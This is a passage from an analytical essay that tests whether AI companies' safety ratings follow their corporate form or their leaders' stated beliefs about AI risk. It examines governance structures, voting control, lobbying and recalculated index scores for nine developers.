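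The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, tried to address this before they allowed the restructuring. Their conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. The chair may observe that board's meetings. The committee can order safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's release criteria. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

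The last condition goes well beyond ordinary PBC law, which only requires directors to balance one against the other. OpenAI is also the only company in the table where outsiders can identify a body, separate from management, with express authority to stop a release. If form affects safety through formal powers alone, OpenAI could be expected to outscore Anthropic, but it doesn't in either main rating.

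Most release decisions never reach that committee. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management. The Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override this group. Because the group only advises, a binding halt depends on the part-time committee learning of a problem early enough and being willing to stop a product that the rest of the company wants to sell.

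### How strong a PBC duty is, and who can enforce it

In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, the lawyers wrote that the PBC form "allows" directors to pursue the public purpose alongside profit, while Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it is "required" to balance the two. Delaware law supports both readings. Directors must balance the two, but the law protects almost any decision they make if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

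Delaware law also limits who can sue a PBC's directors. Directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so a member of the public cannot sue Anthropic for neglecting "the long-term benefit of humanity". Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can bring a claim that directors failed to balance the interests properly. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

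Anthropic's listing therefore made its duty much easier to enforce, at least formally. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range in its filing, the company would be worth about $1.25 trillion and a 2% stake about $25 billion. Very few investors could have assembled a stake that large, but thousands of funds can hold $2 million of stock.

Shareholders probably wouldn't sue to demand more caution. If Anthropic skipped two months of tests to release a model before a rival did, a shareholder who sued would have to argue that the directors gave too much weight to the shareholder's own financial interest, and show that no sensible person could have made the same choice. Shareholders would have more reason to sue directors for sacrificing too much profit.

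The trust adds little outside enforcement. According to the lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both have an interest in Anthropic's profits. OpenAI, by contrast, made its commitments to two attorneys general with authority over the Foundation, and either could go to court without owning stock if they thought OpenAI was ignoring its commitments. This is the strongest legal difference between the two mission-bound companies, though it depends on elected officials who have many other duties.

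A company can also end this duty by giving up its PBC status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only the approval of its board and an ordinary majority of its shareholders to do so, unless its charter sets a higher bar. At Anthropic, the founders alone have that majority, but the trust's directors could refuse the board's approval. At OpenAI, the attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

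### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and has no shareholders of its own. Hassabis answers to Alphabet's management, so whoever controls Alphabet also controls Google DeepMind.

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Its annual report for 2024 listed about 5.8 billion Class A shares and 860 million Class B shares. That gives Class B holders 8.6 billion of roughly 14.4 billion votes, or 60%. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own nearly nine-tenths of Class B, so together they have about 52% of the votes.

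On those figures, the third-ranked company in the Future of Life Institute's index is founder-controlled too. The earlier description of it as part of an ordinary for-profit company is legally correct but misleading about who controls it. If Alphabet's other shareholders united to demand faster or slower releases, Page and Brin could outvote them.

This is arguably a weaker kind of founder control than Meta's. Neither founder has a majority alone, so they must agree. Their combined majority is also thin, and because a Class B share generally becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it, moderate sales could take them below half. Both sit on the board, and Brin has returned to hands-on work on Google's AI models, but neither is chief executive, and professional managers run the company.

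Hassabis is a founder of DeepMind, but he is not one of the founders who hold the controlling votes in Alphabet. His views on AI risk are much better known than theirs. He can have strong beliefs about safety and a great deal of influence, but Alphabet could still replace him. Coding Google DeepMind as "founder-controlled" and then using Hassabis's statements to measure its founders' beliefs confuses DeepMind's founders with Alphabet's.

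The Future of Life Institute couldn't determine which internal body, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. It asks the company to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. An internal safety council may well be influential, but if executives can overrule it, they still decide whether a release goes ahead.

### Meta and xAI

Meta is the clearest case in the table of control by one person. Zuckerberg holds more than 50% of the votes, according to The Information, although he owns less than 15% of the company. He is also chief executive and chairs the board. The directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them. Other Meta executives can delay a model, but not for long against his wishes.

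xAI used to be a separate company and is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite business, which listed its shares in June 2026. Before the listing SpaceX adopted a dual-class structure that gave Musk supervoting shares, as The Information reports. He already had most of the votes: SpaceX's earlier filings with the US communications regulator put his share at nearly four-fifths. The merger means that a fairly small part of a large company's business now produces xAI's models, but it leaves the same person in charge.

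The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking breaches of its risk thresholds to deployment decisions. Without a written rule to cite, an employee who measured a dangerous capability would have to convince Musk or someone he had appointed.

These cases count against the simplest version of the form hypothesis, that protection from shareholders makes a company safer. Zuckerberg and Musk have that protection, as do Page and Brin when they agree. Their companies rank third, fourth and seventh. Companies with this protection can evidently have quite different safety records, so a defender of the form hypothesis has to argue that safety depends on a company's legal purpose or on the independence of the people enforcing it.

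### The Chinese companies and Mistral

Outsiders know much less about the other four. The Future of Life Institute recommends that all four publish their governance structures, and it found no clear structure at Z.ai.

DeepSeek is the easiest to classify. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of it directly and indirectly, according to Chinese company records reported in early 2025. He also founded the hedge fund that paid for its early work. New investors may have reduced his share since then, but they would have had to buy a large stake to end his control.

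Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its founders and their allies form the largest voting group but hold well under half the votes. State-backed funds are among the other investors. It is fair to call the company founder-led, but probably not founder-controlled.

Alibaba Cloud is part of Alibaba Group, whose structure looks a little like Anthropic's. A partnership of current and former senior managers has the exclusive right to nominate a majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Changing these rules takes 95% of the votes cast. Alibaba adopted the rules to preserve its business culture, and it has no legally binding public purpose. A special body that picks most of the directors therefore doesn't make a company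 mission-bound unless the company also has such a purpose.

The state can also stop a release by any of the three Chinese companies, since developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator before launch. The Future of Life Institute attributes these companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. Corporate form may matter less where the government makes more of the decisions.

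Mistral is a private French company run by its three founders. Its largest outside investors include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which took a stake of about 11% in 2025. Mistral doesn't publish how the votes divide, and French law lets a private company of its type write almost any voting rules into its articles. The founders could control the company alone or jointly with investors. A comparison that depends on this should be run under both assumptions.

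### The missing ordinary company

None of the American companies in the Future of Life Institute's table is an ordinary corporation whose outside shareholders could vote in a new board. SaferAI's list has three:

- Microsoft has one vote per share, and no founder or investor comes close to a majority.
- Amazon also has one vote per share, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, holds less than a tenth of them.
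- NVIDIA is the same, with its co-founder Jensen Huang holding under 4%.

The institute's ranking therefore can't show how Anthropic and OpenAI compare with the kind of American company the form hypothesis is mostly about. SaferAI's ratings allow that comparison, but they cover only published safety frameworks.

### Whether Anthropic is founder-controlled as well

Anthropic's founders choose only a minority of the board, so the company narrowly falls outside the definition of founder control. Mowshowitz thinks this understates their power and expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" for stock exchange purposes. Nasdaq gives that status to companies where one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

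The two views differ mostly over what would happen in a serious dispute. If the trust's directors decided to dismiss Amodei for releasing a model too early, they would have the formal power to do it. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and employees who own stock and admire the founders might agree. OpenAI's staff got Altman back by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff may be able to have a similar effect by voting. But the founders would have to act together, and some might side with the trust. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders.

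The balance will also change with time. Class F lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after Class F lapses, which would make Anthropic more clearly bound to its mission.

It makes most sense to record both that Anthropic is mission-bound and that, since November 2026, its founders have controlled most votes outside the trust's board seats. Only the first fact applies to the July 2026 index. According to The Information, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before the listing. The index scored Anthropic a few weeks after the trust had first filled a majority of the board and then lost that majority through a resignation.

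## What each company's leaders believe about AI risk

Testing whether safety ratings follow leaders' beliefs requires measuring those beliefs, which outsiders can't do directly. Signed statements and interviews are easy to find, but leaders give up little by signing or speaking. Actions that lose a company money or influence are harder to fake, but they are rarer and usually have more than one explanation.

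### Possible measures and what each misses

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But signing committed nobody to act, and someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed in good faith. A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a leader's beliefs, since xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all date from 2023 and the organisers may not have approached their leaders.

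FLI's October 2025 statement goes further, calling for a ban on superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current Anthropic employees, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI as signatories. As of July 2026, Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only chief executive of a rated company to have signed.

This statement measures support for a policy as much as it measures fear. A leader may think catastrophe quite likely and still refuse to back a ban, perhaps because they expect rivals to ignore it. Signatories may also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, signed the statement and also graded companies for the index. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he told Hardin (2026) that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium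 in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and Amodei has put it at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The two figures may not refer to the same event, because people use "doom" to mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Inside an AI lab, 10% can also be shorthand for "nobody knows". A five-point difference between two leaders therefore means very little, though there is probably a meaningful difference between a leader who gives 20% and one who calls the whole subject unscientific.

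Sworn testimony may be little more reliable than other statements about AI risk. Lying under oath is a crime, but it is hard to prove that a forecast was a lie. Witnesses also have their own interests. Musk, for example, was suing OpenAI when he told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all."

Lobbying is more informative, because laws can cost a company money. In 2024 most of the American developers faced the same question when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill whose safety requirements for large AI models included outside evaluations and incident reports. The Future of Life Institute's file on each company shows how they responded:

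- Musk supported the bill publicly.
- Anthropic objected to parts of the bill and helped reshape it, and Amodei then gave it cautious support.
- OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed it.

Judged by this bill alone, Altman and Hassabis look more like Zuckerberg than like Amodei, although both had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Musk looks the most worried. But a leader could oppose the bill for innocent reasons, for example because he sincerely prefers one national law to fifty state laws, and could support regulation out of self-interest. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting rules that would protect them as incumbents. Musk's company was well behind its rivals in 2024 and might have gained from a law that slowed them down.

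### Amodei and Altman

Amodei's warnings have become more severe. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that by September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later he published a post calling for a slowdown and warning that large groups of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

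Anthropic was about to sell shares when he wrote that post, and some people read the company's warnings as marketing. The best evidence against this reading comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had little reason to help Anthropic sell shares. He resigned from the company in September 2026 and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and has a stake in how the company looks, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

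If Coxon is right, Amodei's public statements may understate what he believes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei doubted whether humanity was mature enough for the power it was about to receive, but also told readers to avoid "doomerism". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was trying to look like a sensible moderate.

Anthropic has also given up money to support its position. It lost the Pentagon contract by its own choice and donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. It also endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois. It has been less consistent about the pace of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that two months after Amodei called for everyone to slow down, the company was developing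 its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Altman's public position has changed more than once. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and asked the US Senate for federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". At a summit in India in early 2026 he suggested that people would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it.

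The Future of Life Institute says Altman sounds slightly more optimistic than he used to, but its evidence stops in early June. Axios reports that in September 2026 Altman and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same month. He is a researcher who thinks most people could die if companies build superintelligence without better ways to control it.

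Altman's calmest statements came in 2025, when OpenAI was seeking approval for its restructuring and asking Washington to override state AI laws. A company in that position would want its chief executive to sound reassuring, though Altman may have become less worried and then more worried as the evidence changed. OpenAI's lobbying also didn't match his statements when he was most alarmed. In 2023, while he was asking senators to require AI licensing, the company was pressing European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act.

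More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups directly, and it endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, in 2026.

### Whose belief counts at Google and Meta

Hassabis has expressed concern about AI risk fairly consistently. He signed the 2023 statement, as did two of his senior colleagues, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim. He has compared AI to nuclear energy as something that "could also be terribly destructive" and called deception by AI systems incredibly dangerous. In 2025 he said it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be, and in January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that he would support a pause.

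Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent, Alphabet, usually emphasizes different risks from Hassabis, but their views differ less than that suggests. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 he said that the biggest risk could be missing out, and in 2026 he spoke mainly about jobs and unequal access to technology. In a 2025 podcast, however, he conceded that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), though he was optimistic because he expected people to rally as the danger grew. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, also signed the extinction statement.

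At Google DeepMind, whose beliefs matter most depends on the decision. Hassabis probably has the most say over safety research and the tests his unit runs before a release, while Alphabet's management decides how Google lobbies and how much commercial pressure the unit faces. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could overrule all of them, but neither has said much in public about extreme risk. Anyone who classifies Google DeepMind as led by a believer in extreme risk is therefore assuming that Hassabis's beliefs influence the company's decisions.

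Meta presents a similar difficulty, but the more worried person there joined recently. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that deception by AI was among the "longer-term theoretical risks" and that Meta focused more on present-day ones. But he thought the concern about biological weapons made sense, and he worried about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. Meta lobbied against strict rules in the EU, California and New York, and it declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

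Alexandr Wang, who has led Meta's superintelligence work since 2025, sounds more concerned. Before joining, he co-wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned that rogue actors could use superintelligence to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Since joining, Wang has given a more commercial reason for caution, saying that people won't trust Meta with a personal AI unless the company acts responsibly. The two reasons could lead to different decisions, because a company that fears losing customers will fix the failures they can see but may neglect dangerous abilities they don't notice.

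Zuckerberg can overrule Wang. He also hired Wang and may have changed his mind since 2024, so his older remarks may not reflect his current views.

### Musk and xAI

Musk is the hardest case for the belief hypothesis. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause for six months, and in 2024 estimated a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". He didn't sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, though two of xAI's co-founders did. Few leaders have warned about AI for longer, and none of the others has more power over their company. Yet xAI has an F for safety, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

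It is more plausible that Musk, who runs several large companies, hasn't given enough attention to building a safety team than that he doesn't believe what he says. The second explanation would defend the hypothesis, but it would mean he had kept up the pretence for twelve years.

Musk may also disagree with the raters about which precautions would help. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to be extremely curious about the universe would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Someone who believes that will see less point in the tests and thresholds that earn good grades. If so, leaders' beliefs do affect what companies do, but the belief that matters is about which precautions work, and signed statements and estimates of the probability of catastrophe don't measure it. Safety ratings could then still follow leaders' beliefs, but a leader's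 fear of catastrophe would not be enough to predict the company's score.

### Mistral and the Chinese companies

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, is the clearest sceptic. He has called the debate about existential risk "ill defined", compared the pursuit of human-level AI to creating God, and told Le Monde in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". He worries more about AI's influence on how people think and vote. He also argues that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. That argument serves Mistral's interests, as warnings may serve Anthropic's, so an outsider can't judge from self-interest which of them is sincere. Mistral has signed the EU code that Meta refused to sign, so a sceptical leader can still accept some safety obligations.

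Zhang Peng is the only rated chief executive to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence, and his company scores D-. About three weeks before the statement calling for the ban appeared, he said that the concept was too vague to tie to a date and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass people only in some respects (Reuters, *Partial superintelligence by 2030*, 2025). He may have thought that banning something so poorly defined would require little sacrifice.

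Z.ai hasn't slowed down since. According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a 2026 memo that "anything short of the summit is failure". By the summit he meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intellect. The company's plan includes AI systems that train themselves, which is close to what many people who warn about catastrophe fear most. It also includes safety constraints that get stronger as the models do. According to TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026), Zhang himself would choose without hesitation to achieve AGI over making a large profit.

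Zhang may still have signed sincerely. He and Tang have both acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks, and the statement would ban superintelligence but not AGI that only matches people. But Zhang, like Musk, is a leader whose public concern has led to few of the practices that raters reward. One possible reason is that Z.ai leaves planning for extreme risks to the Chinese government, an approach that a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called "complete passivity".

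Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is not evidence that he is unconcerned. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference in late 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he was mostly talking about jobs. Alibaba's leaders seldom mention extreme risk either.

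### Why words and conduct diverge

The Future of Life Institute found a gap between what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say and what they do. This could mean that leaders' beliefs have little effect on company conduct, or that their statements are a poor guide to what they believe. The evidence for deciding between these explanations is more useful for some of the three companies than for others.

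Google DeepMind is the least useful case for judging whether safety ratings follow leaders' beliefs. Reviewers contrasted what Hassabis says with how Google behaves politically, but Hassabis doesn't control Google's lobbying. Industry groups that include Google have opposed safety bills in California, New York and Illinois. If Alphabet's managers are less worried about AI risk than Hassabis, the lobbying may be consistent with their beliefs.

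At OpenAI, the person speaking about AI risk, Sam Altman, does run the company. His tone changed a lot between 2023 and 2025, but OpenAI opposed or tried to soften binding rules throughout. Either his tone reflected his beliefs and those beliefs had little effect on the lobbying, or his statements are a bad guide to what he believes, and nothing he has said in public can settle which is true.

xAI gives the best evidence that belief has little effect on conduct, because Musk is consistent and has nobody above him. Even there, the conduct has to be the right kind. A worried leader might keep building because a less careful rival would take the lead if they stopped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all support a pause only if well-resourced rivals, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time. Racing ahead is therefore compatible with real fear. It is harder to explain in this way why a company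 has no safety team, or no rule connecting dangerous test results to release decisions, since neither would cost it much speed. xAI lacks both.

Anthropic isn't on the institute's list, but the evidence the institute gave graders describes a similar gap there, with Amodei's warnings growing sharper while the company weakened its promise to pause. Because the gap appears at both the first-ranked and seventh-ranked companies, it is less useful for explaining the ranking.

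Coxon's account supports the view that leaders' statements are a poor measure of their beliefs, and suggests that leaders tend to sound calmer than they are. Critics who suspect hype think leaders exaggerate their alarm. If both are right about different leaders, ranking them by how alarmed they sound won't work, but a division between those who warn of catastrophe and those who don't may still hold.

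Inferring leaders' beliefs from their companies' conduct, rather than from their statements, would make the belief hypothesis true by definition, because a leader would count as worried only if their company acted carefully. Using lobbying as the evidence would avoid some of this problem, since a company's lobbying can differ from how carefully it tests its models. But lobbying also counts toward the index's grades, so it can't serve as an independent measure here.

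### Two codings

Both codings below therefore rely on public statements. The narrow coding records whether the company's chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement. It is crude, but it leaves almost no room for judgment. Leaders also can't have signed to improve their companies' grades, because FLI's index didn't exist yet.

The broad coding includes any leader who has publicly warned, in their own name, that AI could cause a catastrophe and hasn't retracted the warning. This adds Musk, whom the narrow coding leaves out. However, it requires a judgment about what counts as a warning, and the person making it probably knows the scores. The codings cover statements only up to June 2026, when the index's graders received their evidence.

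| Company | Narrow: signed in 2023 | Broad: warns of catastrophe | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Private views may be stronger |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Altman's tone has changed repeatedly |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Pichai, who is senior to Hassabis, didn't sign |
| Meta | No | Yes for Wang, no for Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg has the final say |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | Rests largely on one signature |
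| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Leaders are mostly silent |
| xAI | No | Yes | Musk's views on what makes AI safe are unusual |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Liang may not be free to speak |
| Mistral | No | No | Little doubt, since Mensch rejects the idea openly |

Google and Meta need the same rule for which leader's beliefs count. Hassabis and Wang, who run the AI units, both count as worried on the broad coding. Of the parent companies' heads, Zuckerberg doesn't, and Pichai is a borderline case because of his remark about the underlying risk. Using Hassabis for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta would favor the belief hypothesis by matching the worried leader with the higher safety score and the unworried one with the lower score.

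The narrow coding has the same weakness at Google, where it would change from yes to no if Pichai were the relevant chief executive. Microsoft, which SaferAI rates and FLI doesn't, is a similar case. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the narrow coding counts Microsoft as a no because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign.

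## Comparing the companies with form and belief taken out of the score

Companies earn points on some rating items for having a protective legal structure or for their leaders' warnings, so the scores would partly follow form and belief even if neither made any model safer. It helps to know how much these items contribute to the scores before comparing companies.

### Where the ratings grade form and belief directly

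At least three of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators directly grade corporate form or leaders' statements. Company Structure & Mandate measures whether a company's legal setup includes "enforceable commitments that prioritize safety over profit incentives". The graders' sheet for this indicator lists public benefit corporation status as one such commitment, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have that status. Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with outsiders. A third indicator records endorsement of the October 2025 statement against superintelligence.

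If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, company structure would be one twenty-fourth of the overall score, so the difference between an A+ and an F on it would change a company's score by 0.18. The two belief indicators together could change it by 0.14. Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 0.65, about twice what all three indicators could produce. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only 0.27, so the three could in principle account for its whole lead. But a reviewer who cares a lot about legal structure could give it much more weight.

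Other indicators overlap with form or belief less obviously. Policy Engagement grades lobbying, which is also evidence of leaders' beliefs, and reviewers mentioned Musk's personal support for SB 1047 when discussing xAI. Existential Safety grades companies on their strategy against extreme risks, and FLI complains in its advice to Mistral on that subject that the company's leadership downplays those risks. The Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, including the governance items that give Anthropic credit for its trust and its leaders' tone.

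### FLI's scores without two domains

Nobody outside FLI can remove just the three indicators, because reviewers grade whole domains. A cruder method is to drop the two domains that contain them, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, and average the other four. Anthropic's remaining grades are C+, B-, B- and D+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7 and 1.3 grade points, which average 2.25.

| Company | Published score | Six domains, from letters | Four domains, from letters | Four domains, possible range |
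|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.25 | 2.25–2.42 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.10–2.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 1.83–1.92 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 1.13–1.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82–1.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73–0.88 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.48–0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07–0.32 |

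FLI appears to round down when it assigns letter grades, so the average of a company's six letters is lower than its published score, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). Errors of this size matter because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only 0.15 apart.

The published totals limit how large the rounding error can be. Google DeepMind's six domain scores must add up to about 12.06 (six times 2.01), but its letter grades add up to 11.7, so rounding removed 0.36 points. Its four-domain average is therefore between 1.83, if all of those points came from the two dropped domains, and 1.92, if none did. By the same method, rounding removed 1.08 of OpenAI's points. At most 0.6 of those can come from the two dropped domains, so OpenAI's true four-domain average is at least 2.10. The last column of the table gives these limits for every company, assuming FLI always rounds down.

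The top four companies stay in the same order, although Anthropic and OpenAI could be almost tied in the most extreme case. Lower down, the ranges overlap for three pairs: Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek and Mistral.

Dropping the two domains shrinks Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind by more than a quarter in the letter grades, from 0.60 to 0.43. In the unrounded scores, the lead falls from 0.65 to somewhere between 0.33 and 0.59. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind stays at 0.15 in the letter grades. In the unrounded scores, it is between 0.18 and 0.42 without the two domains, so it may have grown.

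That is a little surprising, since OpenAI has the PBC status and the controlling charity that FLI's structure indicator is meant to reward. Yet it gets only a C for governance, one step above Google DeepMind's C-. The other three governance indicators all concern whistleblowing, where reviewers thought OpenAI's record fell short of its policy. Either the reviewers gave its legal structure little credit, or that credit did not outweigh the other indicators. The circularity therefore helps explain Anthropic's score much more than OpenAI's.

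A stricter comparison keeps only Risk Assessment and Current Harms, the domains that depend least on policies and plans. Averaging the letter grades gives Anthropic 2.50, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 2.15 each, and Meta 1.00. OpenAI has the highest unrounded score for Risk Assessment, so its tie with Google DeepMind may hide a small lead. With only two domains, though, it is hard to say that OpenAI is safer than Google DeepMind.

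### Whether governance should come out at all

A similar calculation is possible with SaferAI's ratings, because their four dimensions count equally. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI scores about 33% and Anthropic about 29%, while Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23%. OpenAI's score barely changes, but Anthropic's drops enough to lose it first place, which implies a governance score of around 50%, well above its average on the other three dimensions.

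The mission-bound companies still hold the top two places, at least six percentage points ahead of the rest. But Anthropic's lead over the highest-scoring ordinary company shrinks by about half. Both ratings suggest that Anthropic gains from items closely related to corporate form and that OpenAI mostly doesn't.

But dropping governance excludes what is arguably a safety practice. Stelling and colleagues include it because clear roles and independent oversight can stop competitive pressure from gradually weakening a company's other precautions. Any company could do most of what they grade under this heading. Google, for example, could appoint an executive risk officer or ask its internal auditors to check its safety framework without changing its charter. The recalculated score omits such steps, even though a company that has taken them deserves credit.

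The same is true of the domains removed from FLI's index. Information Sharing includes two practices that do not depend on who elects the board: publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything) and publishing a specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic publishes both, OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI has published some system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither.

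Taking form and belief out of the score can also hide their effects on safety practices. Suppose a trust picks directors who care about safety, and those directors insist on an internal audit. The good mark for auditing is then a result of the company's form, as the form hypothesis predicts, so removing it hides part of the effect the comparison is meant to find. The belief hypothesis has the same problem if a worried chief executive insists on telling the public about dangerous test results.

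The full scores therefore probably exaggerate the link with form and belief, and the reduced scores probably understate it. A better test would remove only the criterion that rewards Anthropic's trust and the one that rewards its leaders' tone, and keep the criteria on auditors and risk officers. SaferAI's separate scores for each criterion make this possible.

### How unusual the rankings are

Counting the alternatives is a simple way to judge a pattern among so few companies. If the label "mission-bound" were attached to two of the nine companies at random, there would be 36 possible pairs, only one of which holds first and second place. The permutation count for the mission-bound companies is therefore 1 in 36, or 2.8%.

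For larger groups, the method adds up the companies' ranks and counts how many groups of the same size have a total at least as low. On the broad coding with Musk included, the companies with worried leaders rank first, second, third and seventh, a total of 13. Of the 126 possible groups of four among the nine companies, seven have a total of 13 or less.

| Group | Ranks in FLI's index | Groups ranking at least as high | Share |
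|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-bound: Anthropic, OpenAI | 1, 2 | 1 of 36 | 2.8% |
| Narrow belief: the same two and Google DeepMind | 1, 2, 3 | 1 of 84 | 1.2% |
| Broad belief: the narrow group and xAI | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| The same with Z.ai | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| The same with Meta, counting Wang's views | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2 of 84 | 2.4% |

The narrow belief coding's 1.2% is lower than corporate form's 2.8% only because the two groups differ in size, so it doesn't show that the belief coding does better. Both groups fill the top places perfectly, and 2.8%, or 1 in 36, is the lowest figure possible for a pair.

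The belief results also depend on which leaders' beliefs count, which the scores can't settle. If the heads of the parent companies are used, and both Pichai and Zuckerberg are classed as unworried, the broad group is Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI. Eighteen groups of four, or 14.3%, rank at least as high, so the result is unremarkable. Under the narrow coding, replacing Hassabis with Pichai leaves only Anthropic and OpenAI. The belief group is then identical to the mission-bound group, so no calculation could distinguish between them.

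The top places are the same in the four-domain scores, so the counts for the mission-bound and narrow groups don't change. If xAI falls below DeepSeek in those scores, as the rounding allows, the count for the broad group with xAI alone rises from 7 to 12 out of 126.

These shares deserve less trust than the significance levels they resemble, because nobody assigned charters or beliefs to companies at random. More importantly, people are asking about mission-bound companies partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were already at the top, so their lead can't also serve as an independent test of the answer. The same two companies led FLI's previous edition, but that adds little, since its review panel was largely the same.

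### Why both hypotheses pass

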